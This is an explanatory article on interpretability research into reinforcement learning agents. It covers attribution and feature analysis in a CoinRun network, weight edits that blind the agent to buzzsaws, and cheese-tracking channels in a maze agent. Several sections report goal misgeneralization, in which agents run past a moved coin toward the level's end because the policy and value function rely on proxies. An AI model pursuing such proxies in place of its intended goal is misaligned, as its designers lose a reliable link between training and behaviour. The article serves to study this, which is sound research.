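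The network's value estimate for an image x is V(x) = F(A(x)), where A(x) is the activations of layer 2b and F is everything the network does afterwards to compute the value. A simple way to divide this value among the activations is to multiply each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it, which is the rate at which the value would change if that activation rose slightly.

This method fails when the rate changes on the way up from zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and it stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives x no credit, even though x alone produced the change in f.

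Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a starting point, or baseline, to the actual activations. Hilton and colleagues used a baseline of zero for every activation and a straight route:

attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα.

Here ∇F is the list of gradients, ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists, and α is the fraction of the route covered, so that αA(x) scales all the activations up together from zero to their actual levels. The attributions have a property called completeness, which means that they add up exactly to the change in output:

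sum of attributions = V(x) − F(0).

A small example shows the difference between the two methods. If F multiplies two activations, F = a₁ × a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, the output is 6. F(0) is 0, so each method has a change of 6 to divide between the two activations.

- **Gradient times activation:** The gradient with respect to a₁ is a₂, or 3, and the gradient with respect to a₂ is a₁, or 2. Multiplying each by its activation gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 3 = 6. The total is 12, twice the actual change.
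- **Integrated gradients:** At a fraction α of the route, the activations are 2α and 3α, and the gradients are 3α and 2α. Averaged over the route, the gradients are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying by the activations gives 1.5 × 2 = 3 and 1 × 3 = 3, for a total of 6.

Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral using ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. In this example, a plain average over those points would give 3.3 and 3.3, so the sum is only approximately right.

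#### Choices behind the numbers

Attributions can satisfy completeness and still divide the total differently, depending on the path. In the same example, if a₁ rises from 0 to 2 while a₂ is still 0, the output stays at 0, so a₁ gets no credit. When a₂ then rises from 0 to 3, the output rises to 6, and a₂ gets all the credit. The attributions are now 0 and 6, which still add up to 6. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. This is a good reason to prefer it, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) treats the straight line as one option among many.

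The attributions also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend choosing one where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the whole output. In the CoinRun network, the baseline output F(0) was about as large as an average value estimate, so the attributions describe how far the current scene's value is above or below that of a fairly ordinary scene. Hilton and colleagues call positive attributions "good news" and negative ones "bad news", which suits this baseline.

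The same calculation works for any of the network's outputs, including those that set action probabilities, but a picture of value attributions explains only the network's estimate of success.

### Applying NMF to the attributions

Many of the sixteen directions found from activations corresponded to scenery, because NMF finds directions that account for most of the activity in the layer. A platform edge that appears in almost every image accounts for a lot of activity even if it hardly affects the agent's chance of success. Hilton and colleagues therefore ran NMF again on the attributions, where a channel counts only to the extent that its response changes the value estimate.

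Attributions can be negative, but NMF cannot handle negative numbers, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows of the table. For example, an attribution of −0.02 becomes 0 in the positive row and 0.02 in the negative row.

The first four of the sixteen activation-based directions were labeled "Short left-facing wall", "Velocity info or left edge of screen", "Long left-facing wall" and "Left end of platform". The four attribution-based directions were labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Coin", "Enemy moving left" and "Agent or enemy moving right". The attribution-based labels are much closer to what a player would list as important in the game. The researchers still wrote them by looking at the strongest examples, so the problem with extreme examples applies to these features too.

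They then built an interface that overlays the attributions on each frame of the agent's play, with one colour per feature. In one image they chose as an illustration, ten combinations of position and feature accounted for more than 80% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. This concentration fits their view that the network identifies objects by small configurations of pixels.

The interface also helped explain some of the agent's failures, which occurred in about 1 in 200 levels. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air. The network has no memory and receives a single image at a time, so it could not detect the buzzsaw while it was hidden. The character drifted too far to the right, and when the buzzsaw reappeared, it was too late to avoid a collision.

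### Two misreadings

Hilton and colleagues looked for errors by searching the agent's play for time steps with an unusually high or low advantage, which can mean that the value estimate was wrong. They found two cases among these in which the network responded to an object that was not there.

In one, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step, although there was no coin at the place that caused the jump. The network responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall, as it would to a coin.

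In the other, the estimate fell from 94% to 85%, again for a single time step. The character was grey-blue in that level and was crouching against a mottled background, and the network responded to it as if it were a buzzsaw. The image also contained a real buzzsaw, but most of the negative attribution was on the character.

Both errors were too brief to affect what the agent did, but they show the features responding to things that only resemble the objects they are labelled as detecting. The yellow-brown shape may have activated the coin feature by its colour and curve alone, or the wall may have contributed. A single frame can't distinguish between these explanations. Showing the network the same shape without the wall could, but Hilton and colleagues don't describe that experiment.

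The buzzsaw case is harder to interpret. In that frame, most of the features, not just the buzzsaw feature, had both large positive and large negative attributions. Hilton and colleagues report that this tends to happen when an unusual event leads to extreme outputs, and that a significant part of the attribution then often lies outside the NMF directions. They have no good explanation for this pattern. "The network mistook the character for a buzzsaw" reasonably summarizes where the negative attribution was, but the labelled features don't fully account for the drop.

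### When coins and walls always appear together

Most attributions have the sign a player would expect, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but some do not. In the image the researchers used to illustrate the four features, the buzzsaw feature has a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right beside it.

Their best guess is that this comes from collinearity, which also makes the maze-distance coefficients hard to interpret. When two things always occur together in training, training can divide the credit between them in many ways without changing the network's estimates. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with coins and long walls, which both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. Training could then produce either of the first two rows below, and the other two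 follow from the same arithmetic.

| Effect of coin | Effect of long wall | Both together | Coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |

All four networks would make identical estimates on every training level, so training gives no reason to prefer one to another. In the second row, the wall has a negative attribution even though it is a sign of imminent success. The negative attribution therefore does not show that the network treats walls as a danger. The +3 is not evidence that training taught the network how valuable coins are either, because its size depends on an arbitrary division of credit.

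In this simplified case, the effects add up, so attribution would at least show the researchers which of the four networks they had. They could then predict what the network would do with a coin on its own. But in the real network, the coin feature can take in part of the neighbouring wall, and later layers can combine the coin and wall signals in ways that don't add up. A positive attribution on a coin beside a wall may then be little help in predicting how the network would respond to a coin anywhere else.

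Ordinary levels can therefore support the claim that the "coin" feature responds to coins at the end of a level and that this response usually raises the value estimate there, but they cannot show that the network values coins themselves. Distinguishing the two requires levels where the coin is away from the wall, which jbkjr and Langosco examined in 2021.

### Clusters of game situations in other agents

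Later research has moved from single objects to whole game situations. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering*, Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2025) studied how an agent's network groups the images it receives. An earlier version appeared in 2024 as *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*.

Zhang and colleagues added a module that operates during training, while Hilton and colleagues analysed a network after training. The module compresses the network's features for each image into fewer dimensions and groups images with similar features into clusters. It was meant to avoid earlier work's reliance on t-SNE, a plotting method that gives unstable results, and on large amounts of hand labelling. Each cluster is a set of whole game images, whereas an NMF direction can be active at only some positions in an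 image.

Zhang and colleagues report that the module revealed semantic clustering, meaning the networks grouped images with similar meanings. They also used the clusters to study how an agent's policy is organised.

A cluster can be misnamed in the same way as a feature. Suppose one cluster in a CoinRun agent contained the moments just before the character touches the coin. A person might call it "reaching the coin", but those images would also show the wall at the end of the level, and the network might group them by the wall. Erasing the coin from the images and checking whether they stay in the cluster would help show whether the grouping depends on the coin or the wall.

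## Testing the CoinRun labels with edited weights and changed levels

The CoinRun labels are based on a person's interpretation of image patches and on attributions that cannot separate a coin from the wall beside it. Hilton and colleagues tested the labels further by editing the network's weights to remove a feature and by training new networks on fewer levels to find out when readable features appear. In 2021, other researchers moved the coin and repeated the feature analysis. The hazard labels did well in these tests. The coin label has much weaker support, partly because none of these studies reports the experiment that would test it most directly.

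### Removing a feature by editing weights

Hilton and colleagues made one copy of the network blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left. Each of these features is an NMF direction, a list of 32 weights with one for each channel of layer 2b. If v is that list and a is the list of activations at one position, the part of a that lies along v can be subtracted:

Pa = a − (v·a / |v|²) v, where P = I − vvᵀ/|v|².

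Here v·a is the sum of the products of matching entries in v and a, |v|² is the sum of the squared entries of v, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. P is a projection matrix that removes the component along v from any activations it multiplies.

Suppose there are three channels and the direction is v = (3, 0, 1). For the activations a = (3, 5, 1), v·a and |v|² are both 10, so the projection subtracts v and leaves (0, 5, 0), with the middle channel unchanged. But for the activations (0, 0, 5), v·a is 5, so the projection subtracts half of v and leaves (−1.5, 0, 4.5). A direction spread over several channels therefore can't be removed without disturbing other signals in those channels. This was a minor problem in CoinRun, where the directions were close to single channels, so the edit roughly amounted to disconnecting one channel from the next layer.

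The filters in that next layer cover 5 by 5 positions, and each position has a 32 by 32 table of weights that connects the incoming channels to the outgoing ones. The researchers multiplied all 25 tables by P without retraining the network, which then computed its outputs as if the feature were absent everywhere in the image.

The researchers found the features through value attributions, which don't show whether the policy uses them. The edits test this, because if removing a feature changes how the agent plays, that feature must have affected the policy.

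#### Deaths by cause

Hilton and colleagues ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded which object the character had hit when it failed.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
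| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Without its buzzsaw feature, the agent died on buzzsaws about 34 times as often. Its other failures changed little. For example, deaths from right-moving enemies fell from 12 levels to 8, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the edit had simply made the agent worse at the game overall, its other failures should have increased too.

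The enemy edit was a little less selective. Deaths from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 12 levels to 97, which is far too many to be chance. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless say that their edits had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They point out that moving enemies can change direction, so an agent that fails to react to a left-moving enemy may hit it just after it turns around, and the death is then counted under right-moving enemies. That is plausible, but the feature may also carry some information about right-moving enemies, and these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

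#### Partial blindness

The last row of the table shows how bad complete blindness would be. Hilton and colleagues ran the original network on levels where the buzzsaws were invisible but still deadly, and it died on them in 32.20% of levels. Removing the feature therefore produced

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%

of the increase in deaths that invisible buzzsaws caused. The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit, but they could not get beyond about 50% on this measure without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that don't go through this feature.

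One candidate is the direction they had labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", although they don't say whether the repeated edits included it. The 39% measures behaviour, so it doesn't mean that the feature carries 39% of the network's information about buzzsaws. An agent with poor information may still jump at the right moment most of the time. "Buzzsaw" describes what the feature contributes well, but it would be wrong to call the feature the network's only buzzsaw detector.

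The article reports no such edit for the coin. On ordinary levels, one might have shown little, because an agent that runs right until the level ends will touch the coin whether or not it detects it. Removing an accurate coin feature could therefore leave the success rate unchanged. The edit would also remove the speed information that the feature picks up from the velocity square in the corner of the image. A more useful test would move the coin off the agent's usual route and leave that square unchanged.

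### Training on fewer levels

Hilton and colleagues could find interpretable features only in networks trained on many game levels, and only in the layer that detects objects. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects but varies little at other levels of abstraction, with only a handful of visual patterns and a few fixed rules. This match between what varies and what they could interpret led them to the *diversity hypothesis* that networks tend to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level.

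For the "only if" half of the hypothesis, they argue that a network trained on levels with little variety can memorise them, so it doesn't need features general enough for a person to recognise. They expect the "if" half to hold very often, because a lack of variety is usually what stops networks from generalising. It won't always hold, since variety can't produce a feature that is irrelevant to the task.

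To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks at each of seven training set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each network on how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its value attributions made sense. The raters weren't told how many levels each network had trained on.

| Training levels | New levels completed, average of two networks | Features interpretable, rater 1 (network 1, network 2) | Features interpretable, rater 2 (network 1, network 2) |
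|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 52.5%, 15% | 8.75%, 3.75% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 22.5%, 13.75% | 8.75%, 6.25% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 11.25%, 15% | 10%, 21.25% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 45%, 23.75% | 26.25%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 90%, 53.75% | 56.25%, 72.5% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 83.75% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 91.25%, 96.25% | 70%, 77.5% |

The raters sometimes disagreed badly. For the first network trained on 100 levels, one rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%, although both saw the same eight features. Even so, every other rating for networks trained on 1,000 levels or fewer is below 25%, and every rating for those trained on 10,000 or more is above 50%. Most of the increase comes between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, where the completion rate on new levels also rises most.

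Hilton and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. The ratings were subjective and noisy. The raters could see graphs of the value estimates, which are smoother when a network has memorised its levels, so they weren't completely blind to the number of levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. Hilton and colleagues describe the results as mainly illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

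The ratings also partly measure whether the network generalises, because raters marked a feature down if background objects affected the value estimate. The background shouldn't matter in CoinRun, but a network that has memorised 100 levels can use it to estimate how far the agent is from the end. In the 100-level network that Hilton and colleagues describe, the value estimate rose smoothly as the level went on, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects. Such a feature may be quite consistent, and a person might be able to explain what it does, but it would still score poorly. Some correlation between the ratings and performance on new levels was therefore likely from the start.

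#### Maps from ten levels

A network can also look competent without having learned much about the game. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each Procgen game. Finishing a level led to the next one, and any failure sent the agent back to the first level. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers shuffled the sequence, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

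*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compares five CoinRun agents, each trained on 10 levels for 1 million steps. At five points in training, Pandev made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced each agent's network. One agent earned extra reward for encountering things it predicted badly, and its maps gradually concentrated on platform edges and collectibles. Pandev takes this as a sign that the agent had learned to attend to meaningful parts of the scene.

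Ten levels are a tenth of the smallest number that Hilton and colleagues tried, and Pandev reports no results on new levels. In a memorised level, the network can use a platform edge as a landmark to identify its position, so a heat map centred on the edge doesn't show that the network detects platform edges in general. The study also compares the agents' "internal representations", but it uses a separate network trained on the images that each agent encountered, so the comparison describes those images rather than the activations inside the agents.

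### Repeating the analysis with the coin moved

The diversity hypothesis gives a reason to doubt the coin label in particular. The level generator varies the positions of buzzsaws and enemies but always puts the coin at the end of the level. Training therefore does little to favor a feature that detects coins regardless of what is next to them.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) reported that CoinRun agents run past a moved coin in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper on goal misgeneralization. In an accompanying post, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco asked whether the value function still assigned the coin a high value while the policy did not respond to it, or whether neither responded to it. They first checked that the published 2020 network also ran past moved coins, then used the tools Hilton and colleagues published.

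The coin had a positive value attribution on ordinary levels, but it generally had none on levels with randomly placed coins.

Next, the researchers recorded play on the changed levels and searched it for features again. Coins had shown up in one feature in the original analysis, but now several features had coins among their strongest examples, in some cases along with buzzsaws or coloured ground. None of these features seemed to detect coins independently of the surroundings. The network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way, but the researchers could not tell how, so they called the results somewhat inconclusive.

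They found a third result clearer. They followed the value estimate through one complete run on a changed level. The estimate may have risen slightly when the coin came into view, but it rose far more when the character was about to reach the wall at the far right. They thought that both the policy and the value function had come to favour the end of the level over the coin.

#### Hilton's replies

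Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also made four comments on the feature analysis that considerably weaken its evidence about the coin label.

First, the analysis mixed two versions of the game. The 2020 network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares. The test images therefore differed from the training images more than the researchers may have realised. This matters because the network has no memory and gets the character's speed from those squares. On the Procgen levels, that area would show part of the background instead. The coin feature also responds to one of the squares, so its attributions could have changed even if the coin had not moved.

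Hilton also pointed out that jbkjr and Langosco had used the changed levels both to choose the features and to calculate their attributions. The method keeps only the directions that account for most of the attribution. If the original coin direction still contributed to the value estimate, but more weakly, the method could have dropped it in favour of other directions. The coin feature would then seem to have disappeared when it had only become less important.

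Even a real drop in attribution could arise in two ways. The layers before the feature might activate it less when the coin is away from the wall, or the layers after it might give the same activation less weight in the value estimate. Suppose a coin at the end wall produces an activation of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 percentage points to the estimate, for an attribution of 2 points. If a moved coin's attribution is only 0.5 points, the activation may have fallen to 1, or it may still be 4 with each unit now adding 0.125 points. Of the two, only a fall in activation would count against the label "coin", because it would mean the feature was failing to detect coins in unusual places. Hilton expected a mixture of both causes and suggested checking.

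His remaining comment, the warning about judging a feature by its strongest examples, applies to the mixed features. If coins appear next to buzzsaws in a feature's strongest examples, that doesn't show that the feature mainly detects coins, or that the network has mixed the two objects together.

#### The experiment that Hilton proposed

These comments suggest a better-controlled experiment. Hilton and colleagues had published weights for both versions of the game, so researchers could take a network trained on Procgen levels and change only the coin's position. They would find the coin direction on ordinary levels, keep it fixed, and measure how strongly it is active and how much it contributes to the value estimate when the coin is at the wall and when it is elsewhere. Comparing the two published networks would also show how much of the original result came from the missing squares.

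The 2022 version of the paper does not report this experiment. Some of the same researchers also tried another approach, described in a set of undated slides, *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*. Chiswick, Braun and colleagues trained a model to generate realistic sequences of play for an agent with memory, then searched for sequences that gave especially high or low value estimates. This avoids the shapeless clouds of colour that gradient-based visualization produces, but the slides contain no test of a coin direction.

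### Value at the end wall

In the 2022 version, Koch and colleagues returned to the value estimate and found that it was high at the end of the level and that the coin made no discernible difference to it. They had trained these agents themselves on Procgen levels, so Hilton's objection about mixed versions does not apply.

An agent guided by that estimate should have stopped at the end wall, but these agents ran through it whenever the researchers made it permeable. Koch and colleagues conclude that the policy and the value function rely on different proxies, meaning things that correlated with reward in training. The value function relies on closeness to the end wall, while the policy relies on rightward movement.

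This corrects the earlier reading that both parts of the network simply favour the end of the level. It also shows that "end wall" is a good description of what raises the value estimate but not of the agent's behaviour, since the agent doesn't treat the wall as a place to stop.

Koch and colleagues also mapped how the value estimate responds to small changes in each pixel. On both ordinary and changed levels, the end wall stood out strongly, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. The signs of the responses were hard to interpret, with some buzzsaws appearing to raise the estimate, so the researchers relied on the size of each response. They conclude only that the wall appears more important than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

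### Networks trained only to predict reward

A value function can do well in training by detecting the end wall, because the wall and the coin come into view at about the same time. A network trained to predict the reward for a single step should be more likely to learn to detect the coin itself, because the wall can be in view for many steps but the reward comes only when the character touches the coin.

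Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, trained networks on about 1 million steps of CoinRun play to predict each step's reward from the images before and after it. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. The two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on held-out steps, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

Filan then edited by hand the images from 16 steps in which the character reached the coin. The correct reward was 10 for every image, edited or not. Both networks predicted an average reward of 9.7 for the unedited images. When he moved the character and the coin to the left together, away from the wall, the average fell to 6.0 in one network and 7.6 in the other. When he put the coin above the character, so that the character jumped up to meet it, the averages fell to 0.15 and 0.3.

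In other tests, the networks did not appear to make errors when Filan extended the platform beyond the coin, so that it no longer ended in a wall, or when he removed the coin. These networks therefore depended on the coin much more than the agents' value functions did. But they detected something closer to "character beside a coin on the ground" than to "character touching a coin". Filan notes that the failure with the raised coin could also come from the coin's height above the ground or from the character's unusual position in the image.

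He also checked whether the networks represented the distance from the character to the coin, which would be enough to predict the reward. He trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a layer's activations. In one network, the best probe for distance had an error of 11.4, compared with 16.9 for a probe on the same layer of an untrained network, so the layer held some information about distance, but it was imprecise. The networks also predicted rewards averaging between 7 and 71 for images of random coloured pixels, although the maximum in the game is 10.

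These networks have no policy, so results from them can't explain why a CoinRun agent runs past the coin. But the results show that a network can respond to coins very reliably on ordinary levels and still fail when the coin is in an unfamiliar arrangement. Any test of the 2020 network's coin feature that moves the coin would have to allow for this, because a randomly placed coin may differ from a training coin in height and background as well as in distance from the wall.

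### Which labels passed

| Label in the 2020 network | Responds where the object is? | Still responds in unusual places? | Behaviour depends on it as the label predicts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw obstacle | Yes, with at least one false alarm | Not tested outside ordinary levels, which vary its position | Yes, with 39% of the effect of invisible buzzsaws |
| Enemy moving left | Yes, judging by its strongest examples | Not tested outside ordinary levels, which vary its position | Yes, with a smaller effect on deaths from right-moving enemies |
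| Coin | Yes at the end of a level, but also responds to the velocity square | Unclear, because the 2021 test changed more than the coin's position | Not tested |

The hazard labels probably did better because of how the game generates its levels. Buzzsaws and enemies appear in many different places, and an agent that doesn't react to them dies before it earns the reward. Training therefore pushed the network to detect them in varied surroundings and to use that information to choose actions. It pushed the network much less to do either for the coin, since an agent that avoided the hazards and kept moving right would reach it anyway.

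## Channels that track the cheese in the maze agent

Researchers can easily redraw a maze with the cheese on another square and everything else the same. Mini and colleagues did this in 2023 with the agent trained on n = 5, and found eleven channels in which a spot of high activation moves with the cheese. They then swapped activations between mazes to test whether these channels' effect on the agent's moves depends on the cheese's position or on something else. None of the CoinRun studies moved only the coin and measured how the coin feature responded.

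### How the researchers found the channels

The maze network consists mainly of three IMPALA blocks, named after an earlier reinforcement learning system. Each block has a convolutional layer, a pooling step and two residual blocks. A residual block passes its input through two more convolutional layers and adds the result to the original input, so information in the input can carry through to later layers.

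The eleven channels are among the 128 output by the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, after eight of the network's 15 convolutional layers. By then, two pooling steps have reduced the 64 by 64 image to a 16 by 16 grid.

The researchers first found channel 55 while looking through channels whose activations differed between the same maze with and without cheese. They then moved the cheese around a maze and checked by eye which of the network's 128 channels followed it. They called the ones they picked out, channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113, the cheese-tracking channels.

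In channel 55, activations are typically about +0.6 where the cheese is and about −0.2 elsewhere. If the cheese moves left, the patch of positive activations moves left too, even when the cheese is far outside the 5 × 5 block used in training. The network therefore detects at least some cheese in unfamiliar places, so a complete failure to detect it can't explain why the agent walks away from distant cheese. The network may still detect such cheese less well, since Mini and colleagues don't report how the strength of the response changes with distance from the corner.

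The negative activations have no obvious pattern, and the researchers suspected they were mostly noise. The next residual block begins by setting negative activations to zero, so its convolutional layers can't use them. But the block also adds its original input to its output, so the negative activations still reach later layers.

The negative values in channel 55 have no visible pattern, but that is weak evidence that they do nothing, because negative activations matter in another agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's network puts negative values at obstacles and spreads them backwards along a planned path, which removes the last few steps and lets another plan form. Nobody has shown anything similar in the maze agent.

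### Swapping activations between mazes

A channel can follow the cheese without the policy using it, and it may also carry information about walls or the mouse. To test for both possibilities, the researchers used resampling, which replaces some of the activations for one maze with those the network computes for another. The idea comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which describes testing an explanation of a network with replacements that should leave its behaviour unchanged if the explanation is right.

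Mini and colleagues' hypothesis can be written as a formula. For a maze A, let c(A) be the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels and r(A) those of the other 117 channels. The rest of the network, F, turns these into action probabilities:

policy for A = F(c(A), r(A)).

The hypothesis is that c(A) depends only on where the cheese is in the image. If maze B has its cheese in the same place, c(B) should equal c(A), and therefore

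F(c(B), r(A)) = F(c(A), r(A)).

B can have completely different walls from A. The hypothesis can also hold if c(B) and c(A) differ slightly, as long as later layers discard the differences and the policy stays the same.

In practice, the test has four steps:

1. Run the network on maze B and save the activations of the eleven channels.
2. Put the mouse on a square of maze A and run the network as far as the layer with these channels.
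3. Replace the eleven channels with the saved activations and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Compare the resulting action probabilities with the original ones, and repeat for other squares.

The saved activations stay the same wherever the mouse is in maze A. If the eleven channels normally carry information about the mouse's position or the nearby walls, the swap replaces it with information from the wrong maze. The other 117 channels still carry correct information about maze A.

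If the hypothesis is right, the agent may act as if the cheese had moved to its position in maze B when that position is different. But some of the other 117 channels may still carry the true position, which would give the network conflicting information.

#### Examples of individual mazes

The paper shows the agent's most likely path before and after each swap in 36 mazes, from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. Swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place generally left the path unchanged. The other swaps always came from mazes with the cheese in the top-right or bottom-right corner.

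When the cheese was in the top right of maze B, the agent tended to go to the top right. This fits the hypothesis, but the agent often goes there anyway, so a swap that only hid the real cheese could produce the same path.

Cheese in the bottom right makes a better test, since the agent has no general habit of going there. In most of these cases the agent went to the top right. Mini and colleagues point out that the unmodified agent also tends to ignore cheese far from the top right, so this result doesn't contradict the hypothesis. But it means the pictures are much clearer evidence that the swap weakens the agent's attraction to the real cheese than that it attracts the agent to a new position. Editing channel 55 directly, which the next section covers, tests the second effect better.

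### Changes at the decision square

The researchers next measured how often a swap changed the agent's most probable action at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

This is good evidence that the eleven channels affect the agent's choice largely through the cheese's position. Both kinds of swap bring in activations from a maze with different walls, but matching the cheese's position removed nearly three quarters of the changes. It would have made little difference if the wrong walls had been the main cause.

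The 40% figure includes any change in the agent's most probable action, so it is not the rate at which the agent followed the new cheese position. Some swaps also gave the agent no reason to change that action, for example if both cheese positions lay along the same branch, or if the agent was already ignoring the cheese and heading for the corner.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this problem in a similar test of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model agent. The researchers moved either the agent or its goal, and used only pairs of situations that shared no optimal action and in which the model chose optimally both times. Successfully transferring the relevant information should therefore always change the action. Swapping activations at all layers always changed it, while swapping a single layer never did, in 456 runs. In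 a control where the action should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases.

The maze result is less clear-cut but more specific, because replacing activations at every layer shows little about where a network stores the information. The 40% figure would be easier to interpret if the maze test used only pairs with different expected actions.

The 11% also needs an explanation, since the hypothesis predicts no change at all. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels weakly affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's position. Some of these changes may have been very small. If the agent gives "up" a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49, a shift of two percentage points is enough to change the most probable action. A fall from 0.95 to 0.55 would not count as a change, because the action would still be the most probable. The researchers don't report how often swapping eleven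 random channels changes the action at the decision square, so the 11% has no baseline.

### Changes over the whole maze

For their other measurement, Mini and colleagues put the mouse on every free square in each of 30 mazes, calculated how much a swap changed the action probabilities, and averaged the results. As a baseline, they did the same for eleven channels chosen at random from those that did not appear to track the cheese.

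| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. Matching it reduces the average change from 1.26% to 0.88%, whereas for the random channels the change is about the same either way. (The position in the right-hand column is random, so it may occasionally be close to the original one, which would make the contrast slightly smaller.)

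The 0.88% fits the hypothesis less well. It should be close to zero, but it is larger than either figure for the random channels. So replacing the cheese-tracking channels disturbs the agent more than replacing random ones does, even when the replacements have the right cheese position.

#### Carrying more, or mattering more

One explanation is that the eleven channels carry much information besides the cheese's position. An activation at this depth depends on a large part of the image, so cheese in the middle of the image can affect about 100 of the 256 activations in a channel. The patch of positive activations in channel 55 could therefore vary with the walls around the cheese, or with the mouse if it is nearby.

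Mini and colleagues favour another explanation, which is that they may have selected channels with more influence on the agent's actions. A small amount of stray information in an influential channel could then do more harm than a large amount in a channel that has little effect on later layers.

Tests on single channels gave some evidence for this. Replacing channel 55 changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31% when it was in a different place. For channel 52, which was chosen at random, both figures were 0.06%. As with the table, this comparison is ambiguous, because the 0.18% could be larger than the 0.06% either because channel 55 has more influence or because more of its content changes from maze to maze.

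Greater influence also can't be the whole explanation. If the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, a same-position swap would change nothing, however influential they were. If influence multiplied every effect equally, it would increase the 0.88% and the 1.26% in the same proportion, so matching the position would still remove only 0.38 / 1.26, or about 30%, of the average change. By this measure, most of the change comes from something other than the cheese's position.

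It would help to compare the cheese-tracking channels with other channels that cause an equally large change when their activations are replaced with those from random mazes. Researchers could also vary one thing at a time, for instance by moving only the mouse, to find out what else the channels carry. Mini and colleagues report neither experiment, but they say the results in the table seem somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

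#### What an average over all squares hides

The average includes many squares where the cheese's position hardly matters. In a dead end, for example, the agent has to turn back whether the cheese is to the left or the right of the exit. Moving the cheese changes the correct direction at only a few junctions.

Suppose a maze has 300 free squares. One swap changes the probabilities by 0.9 percentage points on every square, which would barely affect where the agent goes. Another changes them by 90 points on three squares and not at all on the other 297. The average change is 0.9 points in both cases, but the second swap could send the agent down a different branch to a different destination.

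The effects of stray information might be small and spread over the whole maze, while the effects of the cheese's position are concentrated at a few junctions. This would explain why matching the position removes about 30% of the average change over all squares but nearly three quarters of the changed actions at the decision square. Mini and colleagues note that their average doesn't distinguish many minor changes from a few pivotal ones. They don't report the changes for each square, which would test this explanation.

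The decision-square result tells us more about what the agent pursues, because at that square going to the cheese and going to the corner require different moves. The average is better evidence on whether the channels carry *only* the cheese's position, and it suggests they don't.

### What selection by eye can miss

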